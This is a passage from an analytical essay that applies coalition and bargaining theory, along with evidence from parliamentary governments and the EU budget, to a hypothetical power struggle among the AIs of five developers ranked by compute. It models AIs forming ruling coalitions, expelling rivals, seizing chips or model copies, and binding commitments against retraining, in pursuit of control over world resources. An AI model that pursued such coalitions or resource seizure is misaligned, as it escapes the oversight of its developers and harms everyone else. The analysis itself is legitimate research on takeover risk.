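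Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same answer from a game with offers and votes. A randomly chosen player proposes a coalition that includes itself, the proposed members vote one after another, and everyone outside it counts as voting against. If no two coalitions have exactly equal power, every equilibrium leads to the same ruling coalition. The choice of proposer therefore doesn't affect the result, though it could decide almost all of it in the Baron–Ferejohn model.

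If the players are nearly equal in power and a majority wins, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. Seven such AIs would stay together, because any smaller majority would have four, five or six members and would itself break up. If one of the seven disappeared, three of the remaining six could safely expel the other three. Removing one AI from a stable group could therefore lead to further expulsions.

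Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952, and the Politburo itself ordered 17 of the deaths. In a hypothetical committee whose five members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, nobody can safely expel anyone, because the strongest has 20 and the others have 22 together. If one of the four weaker members dies, the strongest outweighs the rest and takes over. If the strongest dies, the three weakest expel the member with 10. When Stalin died in March 1953, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria became the most powerful man in the country, and Beria's colleagues removed him within four months.

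This is an illustration, not a test, because nobody measured the members' power. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a struggle between two factions would explain one of their three episodes just as well. There is broader evidence that partners are dangerous where promises don't bind. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The survey also describes many regimes in which several factions coexist because none can defeat the others.

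### Who would rule among the five developers?

Under majority rule, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI form the ruling coalition. Google DeepMind has 1.583 million H100e, less than the 1.611 million that Meta and SpaceXAI have together, so it can't expel them both. Every other winning trio either has more compute in total or includes a member that could expel the other two. OpenAI can't take Google DeepMind's place because, with 1.743 million H100e, it would expel Meta and SpaceXAI as soon as everyone outside the trio was gone.

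If the three share the prize in proportion to compute, they get about 50, 31 and 19 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic get nothing, although OpenAI has the most compute. The size principle picks the same trio because it is the lightest winning coalition, and the trio is also safe.

It is only just safe. The margin between 1,583 and 1,611 is 28,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of Google DeepMind's compute and far smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of it. If Google DeepMind has slightly more than 1,611, Meta and SpaceXAI can't restrain it, and Anthropic replaces Meta. On these estimates the choice between Meta and Anthropic is close to a coin toss. Here is the ruling coalition across Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind if the other four medians are right:

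| Google DeepMind's compute, thousand H100e | Ruling coalition |
| --- | --- |
| 1,008 to 1,057 | Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| 1,059 to 1,321 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| 1,323 to 1,610 | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| 1,612 to 1,742 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |
| 1,744 to 2,549 | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI |

SpaceXAI, the smallest developer, is in every row. Google DeepMind loses its place if it has more compute than OpenAI, because the others then prefer OpenAI as the smaller partner. At the median estimates, OpenAI could likewise get into the ruling coalition by giving up just over 160,000 H100e, about 9 percent of its compute. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that players might want to give up power for this reason. OpenAI would have to destroy the chips or otherwise prove that it couldn't use them, since chips that are switched off can be switched on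 again.

The effect of a higher quota on the result is hard to predict. The quota applies again at each round of expulsions, so raising it makes winning harder but also protects small coalitions from breaking up.

| Quota, as a share of the remaining compute | Expelled |
| --- | --- |
| Just over 50% | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 60% | Nobody |
| Two-thirds | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic |
| 85% | SpaceXAI |
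| 95% | Nobody |

Under a two-thirds rule, the other four developers together have 4.384 million H100e, enough to expel OpenAI. No pair among the four has two-thirds of this total. Some trios do, but each contains a pair that would expel its third member, so the four are safe from each other. This result holds under a larger error than the majority-rule result does, but OpenAI is expelled only because it is the largest. If Google DeepMind had 161,000 H100e more than its median, it would be expelled instead.

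The model also assumes that power never changes, which is implausible for AI developers. Under majority rule, Google DeepMind needs only 28,000 more H100e to dominate both its partners, and Google could supply them by reassigning less than 1 percent of its chips. Meta and SpaceXAI would surely consider this before helping to expel anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues leave repeated games with such shocks to power to future work.

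### If players can take or give away resources

In this model, expelling a player doesn't make the winners stronger. In a real conflict, the winners might seize the expelled player's resources, which can make every victory dangerous for one of them.

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) studied states that want more resources but also want to survive. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, they later asked whether such states could be safe with nobody to enforce agreements. Their book with Rose separates two kinds of stability. *System stability* means that no state risks losing its sovereignty, and *resource stability* means that the distribution of resources changes only because some economies grow faster than others. In a system with only the first kind, a small state may survive but lose much of what it has.

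In the game with shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent, suppose a coalition needs more than half of all resources to defeat the others. A and B can attack C and take 5 points each, which leaves each with exactly half and safe from the other. C can survive by giving A 5 points, half of its own resources, before the attack, so that the shares are 50, 45 and 5. A then has as much as the attack would have given it. Any further gain would put A above half and let it take everything, so neither B nor C will help it against the other. B and C together have only half and can't defeat A.

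In Jordan's *pillage games*, introduced in *Pillage and property* (2006), any coalition can take what it likes from any weaker one without using up resources or risking failure, and those who neither gain nor lose can stand aside. C's bargain fails under these rules because B, with 45 percent, can take C's 5 percent while A stands aside. Shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent are more stable. If A attacks B, C joins B's defence because it knows it would be next, and their combined 50 percent matches A's. Jordan shows that the stable set of a pillage game amounts to a core for players who look ahead in this way, and calls it an endogenous balance of power.

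In the version where a coalition needs more than half of all the wealth, the stable set contains only divisions in which one player has exactly half, or in which the number of players with equal shares is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). These numbers differ from the 3, 7 and 15 of Acemoglu and colleagues because players who can transfer wealth can adjust their holdings until they balance exactly, while players with fixed and slightly unequal powers can't.

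An exact balance is fragile. If A has half of the resources and grows 1 percent faster than the others, the balance is gone. Developers that multiply their spending on compute several times a year could hardly maintain one for long. An exact balance may also be wasteful. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) argues that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient way of allocating resources. For example, the AI that could make the best use of some chips might become too powerful if the others let it have them.

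None of the five developers has close to half of the total, so C's method of securing its safety would require a lot of compute. Bringing OpenAI up to half would take about 1,320,000 H100e, more than Anthropic's entire supply.

Smaller transfers can still decide who is in the ruling coalition. If SpaceXAI leases the 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Google DeepMind outweighs Meta and SpaceXAI together, and the ruling coalition under majority rule becomes Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Anthropic would not be in it without the lease. SpaceXAI keeps its place, but its proportional share falls from 19 to 9 percent, so it would want the rent to make up the difference.

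The assumption that pillage wastes no resources fits AI poorly. Fighting over a data centre could wreck it, and captured chips are useless without electricity and engineers. The formal models above also only move resources from one player to another, so they cannot represent the theft of an AI model, where the thief gains a copy and the owner keeps the original.

### Could AIs bind themselves?

Whether promises bind makes an enormous difference to the strongest player. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the player with 10 gets nothing if it can't promise to spare its partners. If it can, it might offer the player with 3 a guaranteed 30 percent of the prize and keep 70. The player with 3 would otherwise get 3/12, or 25 percent, so it should accept. (The players with 4 and 5 could then make offers of their own, and the raids would start again.)

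AIs might be able to make promises that people can't. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists several ways they might do this. Tools that reveal a model's internal workings could let others verify its commitments. An AI could also hand its decisions to a successor with known goals, or put its bargaining rules in a document that outsiders can audit.

DiGiovanni's model has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two phases. In the first phase, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. Each can also gather information about the other's commitments, refuse to receive it, or spend time preparing. The phase ends when both know which *program*, or complete procedure for bargaining, the other has chosen. In the second phase, the programs make demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they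 are incompatible, as when Alice has committed to demanding 50 percent and Bob 70, each agent does what it planned to do without an agreement, which may be to fight.

A program can respond to the other side's program. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Alice might also refuse to learn what Bob has committed to, so that he can't gain by committing first. This is risky because Bob may be doing the same.

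The ability to make binding commitments doesn't guarantee a deal. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, but not that they reach an equilibrium or even have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before the programs are fixed. DiGiovanni expects commitments to be less credible in reality and agents to have some private information, but doubts that this would change which measures against AI conflict are most promising.

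With only two agents, there is no outsider to lure a member away from a coalition. A third agent creates problems that the model doesn't cover. While Alice and Bob are working out their commitments, Carol can make Bob a better offer. And if all three agree to share something, Alice and Bob may later want to release each other from the agreement and cut Carol out. A commitment that two parties can cancel by mutual consent is enough when they are the only agents, but it doesn't protect a third.

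One remedy is to require every member's consent before anyone can leave or change the agreement. Each member can then veto changes, so any division they agree on is in the core. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI could protect themselves from each other this way even if one later grew much stronger. The kill switches in Forethought's proposal would have a similar effect through hardware, as long as the stronger party couldn't disable them.

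The commitment must also bind whoever controls the AI, because a developer could retrain an AI the day after it sincerely promised to spare its partners. For companies in peacetime, the models with binding deals fit reasonably well because courts enforce many agreements, though a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice binds them only for those 90 days. In an open struggle among AIs, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues seems the safer starting point until someone shows that three or more AIs can verify each other's promises.

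## What parties in coalition governments receive

When no party has a majority in parliament, several parties often govern together and divide the ministries among themselves. These governments provide the largest body of evidence on how the members of a winning coalition share the gains. Each party usually votes as a bloc, and the numbers of seats and ministries it holds are public.

### Gamson's law

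In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that the members of a coalition expect to share its gains in proportion to the resources they bring. If this is true of governments, a party that supplies 30 percent of a coalition's seats should get about 30 percent of the ministries, even if another party could easily have replaced it. Political scientists call this prediction *Gamson's law*.

Suppose that OpenAI forms a majority with Anthropic and SpaceXAI in the five-developer example. The prize could be divided in very different ways:

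| Rule for dividing the prize | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to compute (Gamson's law) | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| In proportion to minimal integer weights | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Baron–Ferejohn model, if OpenAI makes the offer | 71% | 14% | 14% |

Anthropic gets about twice as much as SpaceXAI under Gamson's law, and the same amount under the other two rules.

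Browne and Franklin published the first systematic test on real governments in 1973. They found that ministries closely followed seats, except that small parties got slightly more than their share and large ones slightly less. Many researchers have since repeated the test. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, use data on 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 parliamentary democracies. With the usual method, linear regression, they get roughly this result:

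share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.80 × share of the coalition's seats

A party with 10 percent of the coalition's seats gets about 15 percent of the ministries, and one with 60 percent gets about 55 percent. The equation explains about 90 percent of the variation, which is unusually high for political science.

Martin and Vanberg argue that this method is wrong for shares, which have to add up to one. The shares predicted by the equation add up to 94 percent in a coalition of two parties and 115 percent in a coalition of five. Martin and Vanberg instead relate the logarithm of the ratio between partners' ministry shares to the logarithm of the ratio between their seat shares. Exact proportionality would give a slope of 1, and they find an average slope of 0.71, so a party with twice as many seats as its partner gets about 1.6 times as many ministries. At that slope, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI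 would get 45, 34 and 21 percent.

The slope also varies a lot between governments. It is significantly lower than the usual estimate in 148 of the 308 governments and significantly higher in 17, so Gamson's law describes a tendency rather than a strict rule. Because Martin and Vanberg's model predicts ministries from seats alone, we can't use it to determine whether differences in bargaining power cause the variation.

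Another problem is that ministries aren't equally valuable. Warwick and Druckman dealt with this in 2001 by studying governments in 12 western European countries from 1946 to 1989 and weighting each ministry by its importance. In 2006 they concluded that both the number and the value of a party's ministries closely follow its seats, and that bargaining strength changes this only slightly.

The importance of ministries may also explain some of the small parties' advantage. Democratic Audit's *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (2016) reports that in France from 1959 to 2014, parties' shares of ministries matched their shares of seats almost exactly once ministries were weighted by importance. In 2012, the French Greens brought 2 percent of the seats to a Socialist-led coalition, which entitled them to one ministry, but they received two. A simple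 count can overstate this kind of advantage if the ministries are minor.

### Voting weights and the formateur's bonus

Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, objected that seats are the wrong measure. In bargaining theory, a party's seats matter only because of the coalitions they can bring to a majority. They therefore replaced seat counts with minimal integer voting weights, the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions. They found that a party's share of the ministries rises in line with its voting weight, and that the *formateur*, the party that forms the government, gets a substantial bonus.

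A working version of the article, Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), covers 682 cases of a party in government, from 14 countries between 1946 and 2001. Its main result is:

share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.15 if the party is the formateur + 1.12 × share of all voting weight in parliament

The average government has 15 ministries, so the formateur's bonus is worth about two of them. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts a bonus about three times as large, 0.45. If the prime minister's post counts as three ministries, the estimated bonus rises to 0.25. So formateurs seem to have an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the model. For the coalition that OpenAI forms, the equation gives OpenAI 54 percent and each partner 23 percent, which is far closer to a division by voting weight than to 71, 14 and 14 percent.

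The bonus nearly disappears if one goes back to seats:

| Measure of a party's size | Formateur's bonus | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all voting weight in parliament | 15 points | 72% |
| Share of all seats in parliament | 7 points | 78% |
| Share of the coalition's own seats | 1 point | 87% |

The measured formateur bonus depends on whether a researcher compares ministries with seats or with voting weights, because formateurs are usually large, and large parties tend to have a bigger share of the seats than of the voting weight. Suppose three parties have 44, 39 and 12 percent of the seats, and parties too small to matter have the rest. Any two of the three can form a majority, so their voting weights are equal. Suppose also that the largest party is the formateur, governs with the smallest of the three and takes 79 percent of the ministries. A researcher who uses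 seats finds no bonus, because the party also has 79 percent of the coalition's seats. A researcher who uses voting weights expects an equal split and attributes the other 29 points to the party's role as formateur.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a real bonus to seats. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that earlier researchers failed to find a bonus because they used seats, which measure voting weight inaccurately. But if seats were only a poor substitute for voting weight, they should predict ministries less well than voting weight does, and they predict them better, even when both are measured as shares of the whole parliament.

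Ansolabehere and colleagues have a good reply to one version of this objection. When they exclude every government formed by the largest party in parliament, the bonus is still 14 points. But the formateur could still be larger than its partners in many of the remaining governments, so this result doesn't rule out the objection.

They also look separately at 36 governments from parliaments in which three parties have equal voting weight. The formateur got 63 percent of the ministries on average, close to the two-thirds that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts if all three parties are equally likely to propose.

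This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The average seat shares in these parliaments were 44, 39 and 12 percent, as in the example above. Under Gamson's law, the largest party would get 53 percent of the ministries if it governed with the second-largest and 79 percent if it governed with the smallest. If about 40 percent of the governments paired a large party with the smallest one, the formateur would also get about 63 percent on average under Gamson's law.

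The largest party formed 26 of the 36 governments, the second-largest nine and the smallest one. If we use these frequencies as proposal probabilities, the two smaller parties can expect less from waiting, so they accept less. The formateur should then keep 78 percent instead of two-thirds, and the largest party's expected payoff is 57 percent, even though it has the same voting weight as the others.

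*Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems* (Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues, 2016) raises a more basic problem. In all but one of 250 cases, the data record the party that ended up with the prime minister as the formateur. They leave out failed attempts to form a government, which are common. After the 1979 Belgian election, forming a government took seven proposals and more than 106 days. Leaving out the failures raises the estimated value of proposing, because parties that proposed and got nothing would have lowered it.

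The prime minister's post also counts as one of the formateur's ministries. In a cabinet of 15, that post alone adds nearly 7 percentage points to the formateur's share, almost half of the estimated bonus. Cutler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu in which the bonus disappeared after they corrected for the prime minister's post. The evidence for a bonus in ministries is therefore weak, although proposing could still benefit the formateur in other ways.

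### Getting into government and dividing the ministries

Most of this research covers only parties that are already in government, so it misses an obvious benefit of bargaining power, a better chance of getting in. Cutler and colleagues also include the parties that got no ministries. Their data cover 16 democracies since 1945, excluding parliaments where one party had a majority. Their model estimates a party's chance of getting no ministries and, if it gets some, the size of its share. Both estimates use the party's seats and its minimal integer weight, so the model can estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

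Voting weight matters more than seat share for getting into government. Ten more percentage points of voting weight reduce a party's odds of staying out by about 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for ten more points of seat share. But once a party is in government, ten more points of seat share raise the ratio of its ministries to its partners' by about 72 percent, compared with only 14 percent for ten more points of voting weight.

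Cutler and colleagues' estimates for the full sample show that voting weights have a small positive effect on the division, so their conclusion that the weights have no effect is too strong. The effect does disappear in complicated parliaments, those with about eight or more pivotal parties. There, seats are also slightly better than voting weights at predicting which parties get into government.

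Martin and Vanberg point out that the model treats each party's share as independent of its partners' shares, although one party's gain is another's loss. Minimal integer weights also only approximate the predictions of bargaining theory, since Montero found that the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts payoffs proportional to them in about 69 percent of cases.

*Beyond Seat Share* (Samoilova, 2026), a master's thesis covering 626 elections in 37 democracies, provides more recent support for the finding about entry. Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik scores improve predictions of which parties enter government, compared with seat share alone. Deegan–Packel and Holler scores, which count only minimal winning coalitions, don't improve these predictions.

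If AIs behaved like these parties, small AIs would get less than bargaining theory suggests. Suppose that the seven minimal winning coalitions in the five-developer example are equally likely, which gives every developer the same chance of being included, and that the members divide the prize in proportion to compute.

| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Average payoff under Gamson's law | Expected payoff in the Baron–Ferejohn model |
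| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 28.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 26.6% | 28.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 18.6% | 14.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Each developer's average payoff is within a percentage point of its share of the compute. SpaceXAI can complete as many coalitions as Anthropic, but its average payoff is little more than half of Anthropic's.

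Bargaining theorists would say that this can't last, because SpaceXAI could replace Anthropic for a smaller share of the prize, and so could demand more. If every coalition had to divide the prize in proportion to compute, the size principle would favour the winning coalition with the least compute, which is Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Cutler and colleagues note that real governments don't follow this logic. They often have more seats than they need, so parties must choose their partners for reasons other than how many ministries they will have to give up.

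### The European Union's budget

Governments in the Council of the European Union also have unequal votes and divide money. According to *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (Widgrén, 2006), only about a fifth of EU spending goes to things that benefit the whole Union, such as research and external relations. Most of the rest supports farmers and poorer regions in particular countries.

Kauppi, Widgren and Carrillo (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, compare two explanations for each country's share of EU spending from 1976 to 2001. One is that governments use their votes to get as much as they can. The other is that the money goes where it is needed, to countries with a lot of farming and low incomes. Kauppi and colleagues attribute at least 60 percent of the spending to voting power, and as much as 90 percent when they use power measures that allow for countries with similar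 preferences voting together.

*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* extends the data to 2012 and tries the nucleolus in place of the Shapley–Shubik index. These are the results of its simplest regressions, which also take account of each country's relative income:

| Measure of power | Points of budget share per point of power | Points of budget share per point of EU farm output | Variation explained |
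| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.55 | 0.35 | 88% |
| Nucleolus | 0.22 | 0.50 | 84% |

With the EU's 2013 budget of about €148 billion, one more percentage point of power would bring a country about €0.8 billion a year if power is measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, and €0.3 billion if it is measured by the nucleolus. Part of this difference arises because nucleolus scores vary more between countries. But even when power is compared in standard deviations, a difference of one is associated with 2.6 percentage points of the budget on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1.4 on the nucleolus. Using the nucleolus instead therefore almost halves the apparent effect of power. More suitable statistical methods reduce both estimates further, though power still has a significant effect.

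The study also reports that power indices explain the budget better than the countries' raw votes do. This is the opposite of the result for ministries, where raw seats do better.

Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Spending is the sum of many separate decisions, which makes it natural to compare with the average payoffs that power indices are supposed to measure. Parties divide ministries in a single bargain within one coalition. If power mainly helps a member join winning coalitions, it could affect a budget that many coalitions have shaped without affecting how any one coalition divides its gains.

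The results may still exaggerate the role of voting power. Large countries have more votes, more farms and more people, but the model in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* includes farm output and income and leaves out population. If the EU paid every citizen the same amount, countries with more voting power would generally receive more, and some of this difference would appear in the model as an effect of voting power.

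The EU's 2004 enlargement was a harder test, because ten countries gained votes at once. Widgrén's power model predicted that their joining would cost €20.1 billion a year. That was more than €15 billion too high for the 2005 budget, because the new members received much less than predicted.

Widgrén replies that the model makes long-term predictions and had worked well for decades. The older members had agreed on the budget framework for 2000 to 2006 before the new ones could vote. Without agreement on the next framework, something like the old one would have continued, which weakened the newcomers' position. Their payments were also rising towards the predicted level.

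This defence is reasonable, but it means that votes can be worth little for years if an earlier agreement has divided the gains. Need doesn't explain the result either, since most of the new members were poorer than the old ones. An AI that joined an existing council might likewise have to wait for the next negotiation before its votes brought it any resources.

### Why resources might matter more than power

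A coalition party's share of seats predicts its share of ministries better than bargaining theory implies it should. Some explanations for this would apply to AI systems better than others.

Cutler and colleagues suspect that parties also bargain over things more important than ministries. Forming a government after an election takes 86 days on average in the Netherlands and 61 in Belgium, but less than three in Norway. Press reports suggest that party leaders spend most of the long negotiations on a joint policy programme and discuss ministries only after they agree on it. A party in a strong bargaining position could use that position to get the policies it wants and then accept an ordinary share of the ministries.

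This would reconcile the evidence with bargaining theory, but nobody can confirm it without measuring how much each party gained on policy. Until then it is a little too convenient, since one could attribute any missing power to the programme. The idea applies easily to AIs. Two AIs might divide chips in proportion to what each contributed, while the stronger one decided what both could use them for.

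The parties' supporters may also matter, because they can compare ministries with seats, but few of them can work out minimal integer weights. A leader who accepts less than a proportional share looks weak to them, even if the party was easy to replace. AIs could face the same pressure only if they answered to others, such as governments or shareholders.

In *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, Carroll and Cox (2007) argue that parties planning to govern together are more likely to win if they agree before the election to divide ministries in proportion to seats, because each then has a reason to campaign as hard as it can. If they divided ministries by voting power instead, a party that won extra seats would often get no more ministries.

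This seems to be one of the explanations most likely to hold among AIs, at least in a contest of strength. Under majority rule, Anthropic's Shapley–Shubik score is the same with 842,000 H100e as with 1,450,000. If its allies rewarded it according to that score, it would have little reason to commit its last 600,000 H100e to the coalition. Extra votes would be useless to a parliamentary coalition that already had a majority, but extra compute could decide who won a conflict, so the allies would want to reward Anthropic for contributing it.

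Proportional division may also be a *focal point*, an obvious solution that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Cutler and colleagues discuss a version of this idea from Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, who argue that proportional division removes one difficult question from a complicated negotiation. The results for complicated parliaments, where voting weight has no effect on the division, fit this argument well.

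AIs could calculate voting weights instantly, but uncertainty about chip counts might still stop them from basing a deal on power. Just above 1,450,000 H100e, Anthropic's score jumps by ten percentage points, while its share of the compute hardly changes. Allies who disagreed slightly about the number of chips would disagree a lot about power, but they could still nearly agree on a proportional split.

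Another explanation drops the assumption that a party is a single player. *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, by Cox (2021), assumes that nobody has a built-in bargaining advantage and that the coalition must include everyone who could deprive it of its majority, who may be individual members of parliament. If a government has 51 of 101 seats, any one of its legislators can bring it down, so each has an equal claim, and a party with 40 of them can claim 40/51 of the gains. An earlier model by Bassi likewise requires a deal to satisfy all of a party's legislators, not just its leader, and also gives proportional shares with no bonus for the formateur.

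This reason for proportional shares would apply to AIs only if an AI's copies could leave a coalition separately and take their chips with them.

Parties may also think that proportional shares are fair. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that the small parties' advantage might come from another fairness rule, under which every partner gets one ministry and the parties bargain over the rest. The 0.07 in their equation is about one ministry in 15. A simpler explanation is that a party can't receive a third of a ministry. Compute is easy to divide, so SpaceXAI couldn't count on such a bonus.

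Fairness is hard to test as an explanation in parliaments because it predicts much the same division as the other explanations, but experimenters in a laboratory can choose the votes and resources themselves. Proportional sharing is weaker outside western Europe, and presidents tend to keep more of the ministries for their own parties, so it may be partly a local custom. AIs trained on human writing might adopt such a custom, but an AI that expected to gain from breaking it would need some other reason to comply.

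One such reason for parties is that they will bargain with each other again. A formateur that keeps five-sevenths of the ministries today may need the same partners after the next election, when one of them might be the formateur. AIs that divided the income from their work every year would be in a similar position. If they instead divided permanent control of most of the world's resources, a partner that got too little might have no later chance to retaliate.

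## Which governments form and how long they last

The size principle predicts coalitions without unnecessary members. The empty core implies that a better offer can always break up a coalition that divides a prize by majority rule. Researchers can test both ideas on governments formed since 1945, because their members and dates in office are public.

### How many governments are minimal winning

In *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, Improta (2023) classified 698 governments from 20 countries, covering 1945 to 2021.

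| Type of government | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Oversized coalition (has a majority and at least one party it doesn't need) | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| One party with a majority | 16.5% |
| One party without a majority | 13.4% |
| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% |

Only 45 percent of these governments fit the size principle, even counting parties that govern alone with a majority, which fit because they have no unnecessary partners.

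The principle looks better when compared with chance. Suppose eight parties have 30, 25, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of the seats. They can form 125 majority coalitions, of which 17 (14 percent) are minimal winning. In Improta's data, 48 percent of majority coalition governments were minimal winning. Parties seem to avoid unnecessary partners, but other considerations often matter more.

Improta takes the slight lead of oversized coalitions as a sign that parties care about policy as well as office. The lead is weak evidence because the data count each government once, however long it lasted, so countries with short-lived governments carry more weight. France, Italy, Finland and Belgium supply 253 of the 698 governments, and oversized coalitions are the most common type in all four. The differences between countries are also much larger than the overall lead. Nearly 80 percent of governments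 in Austria and Germany were minimal winning, while Malta, Spain and Switzerland had no minimal winning governments.

Some parties get into government even though their seats are not needed for any majority. In Samoilova's data, 329 parties were dummies, meaning that they belonged to no minimal winning coalition. Twenty of them, or 6 percent, joined the first government after the election, compared with 32 percent of the other parties.

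### Policy, divided oppositions and insurance

A coalition may include a party it doesn't need for a majority because that party makes agreement on policy easier. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties prefer partners with similar positions. He expected *minimal connected winning* coalitions, which hold a majority and consist of parties next to each other on a political scale. If any member left, the coalition would lose its majority or have a gap in its stretch of the scale.

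For example, suppose the five developers' AIs have to agree on the length of a pause in training. Their invented order, from the shortest ideal length to the longest, is OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. In minimal integer weights, they have 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and four votes win. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a majority without Meta, but any compromise between them is likely to be close to what Meta wants. Axelrod's theory therefore allows a coalition of all three, even though it has one more vote than it needs.

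In 1973, Abram de Swaan assumed that each party wants a majority coalition whose policy will be as close as possible to its own. On this assumption, Google DeepMind might bring Anthropic into a coalition with OpenAI just to balance OpenAI's preference for a short pause.

In the same example, Google DeepMind could govern as a minority and get its preferred policy with only two of the seven votes. It is the weighted median, so no majority prefers any other length to Google DeepMind's choice.

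This is also an exception to the instability results, which are about dividing a prize. With two or more independent issues, some majority usually wants to change any given policy.

In his 1990 work on minority governments, Kaare Strøm explains why the opposition may be content with this arrangement. Parties can often influence policy from outside the government, and joining it can lose them votes. Müller, Bäck and Hellström (2023) report in *Coalition dynamics*, a review of coalition research, that voters punish governing parties much more often than they reward them.

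Some minority governments also have a majority in practice. The Loop's *It’s time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability* distinguishes those that have a public agreement with a supporting party from those that have to find votes for each law. In a sample of 30 countries, minority governments with such an agreement were as stable as majority governments, while those without one were less stable. Sweden's right-of-centre coalition, which has a written agreement with a party outside the cabinet, went through 2024 without a serious challenge, according to the country report *Sweden*. The supporting party is much like a coalition member that gets policy concessions instead of ministries, so the 24 percent figure for governments without a majority somewhat overstates how often the size principle fails.

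Craig Volden and Clifford Carrubba (2004) explain why coalitions include more parties than they need for a majority: the extra members are insurance against defection. Coalition partners often pass each other's favourite laws one after another, and a party whose own law has passed has less reason to vote for the next one. In a minimal winning coalition, any member can then stop the rest from getting what they were promised. If the coalition can spare a member, the others can expel a defector and still pass their laws, so defecting is less attractive.

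This insurance would require a coalition of nearly all five developers. To keep a majority of the compute after losing any one member, the coalition needs both large developers and two of the small ones. The members would then gain little by excluding the last small developer.

### How long governments last

Lawrence Dodd argued in *Coalitions in Parliamentary Government* (1976) that minimal winning governments last longer than larger or smaller ones. Average lifetimes alone are a poor test of this, because regular elections end many governments that would otherwise have continued. Researchers therefore use *survival analysis*, which estimates a government's *hazard*, the chance that it will fall at a given moment if it is still in office. They count a government that reaches a regular election as having survived until then.

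Two schools of research disagreed about how to model a government's lifetime. One explained it by the government's attributes, such as its size, and the other treated the government's fall as the result of random events. *A Unified Model of Cabinet Dissolution in Parliamentary Democracies* (King, Alt and colleagues, 1990) combined the two approaches. In this model, a government's attributes determine its expected lifetime, and chance determines when it actually falls. Paul Warwick's *Government Survival in Parliamentary Democracies* (1994) added evidence that coalitions fall sooner if their members are further apart ideologically.

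Researchers also disagreed about whether governments become more likely to fall as they get older. In *Cabinet survival and competing risks*, Diermeier and Stevenson (1999) separated two ways a government can end early. They found that the risk of an early election rises over time, while the risk of being replaced without an election stays roughly constant. The rising risk makes sense because parties lose less from an early election when a regular one is due soon.

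*Party-System Polarization, Legislative Institutions and Cabinet Survival in 28 Parliamentary Democracies, 1945–2019* (Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld, 2020) applied this method to European governments. The 723 governments in the data lasted, on average, 60 percent of the time available to them. Early elections ended 152 of them, and 277 were replaced between elections. The remaining 41 percent ended for technical reasons, such as a regular election or the death of a prime minister.

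Holding a majority reduces a government's risk of an early election by about 73 percent and its risk of replacement by about 59 percent, when the number of governing parties and several other factors are held constant. But each additional party raises the risk of replacement by 30 percent, so a four-party majority coalition has only about a 10 percent lower risk of replacement than a single-party minority government. Including parties it doesn't need for a majority may protect a coalition if one partner defects, but it also means more partners to keep satisfied.

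Improta (2023) estimated the hazard for each type of government separately in *Staying Alive*, a thesis on 21 democracies. To express the results in years, suppose that a quarter of single-party majority governments fall before the end of a four-year term and that each type's hazard is constant.

| Type of government | Estimated hazard, compared with one party with a majority | Implied share that fall early | Implied average lifetime |
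| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One party with a majority | 1 | 25% | 3.5 years |
| One party without a majority | 2.9 | 57% | 2.7 years |
| Oversized coalition | 4.2 | 70% | 2.3 years |
| Minimal winning coalition | 4.3 | 71% | 2.3 years |
| Several parties without a majority | 4.7 | 74% | 2.2 years |

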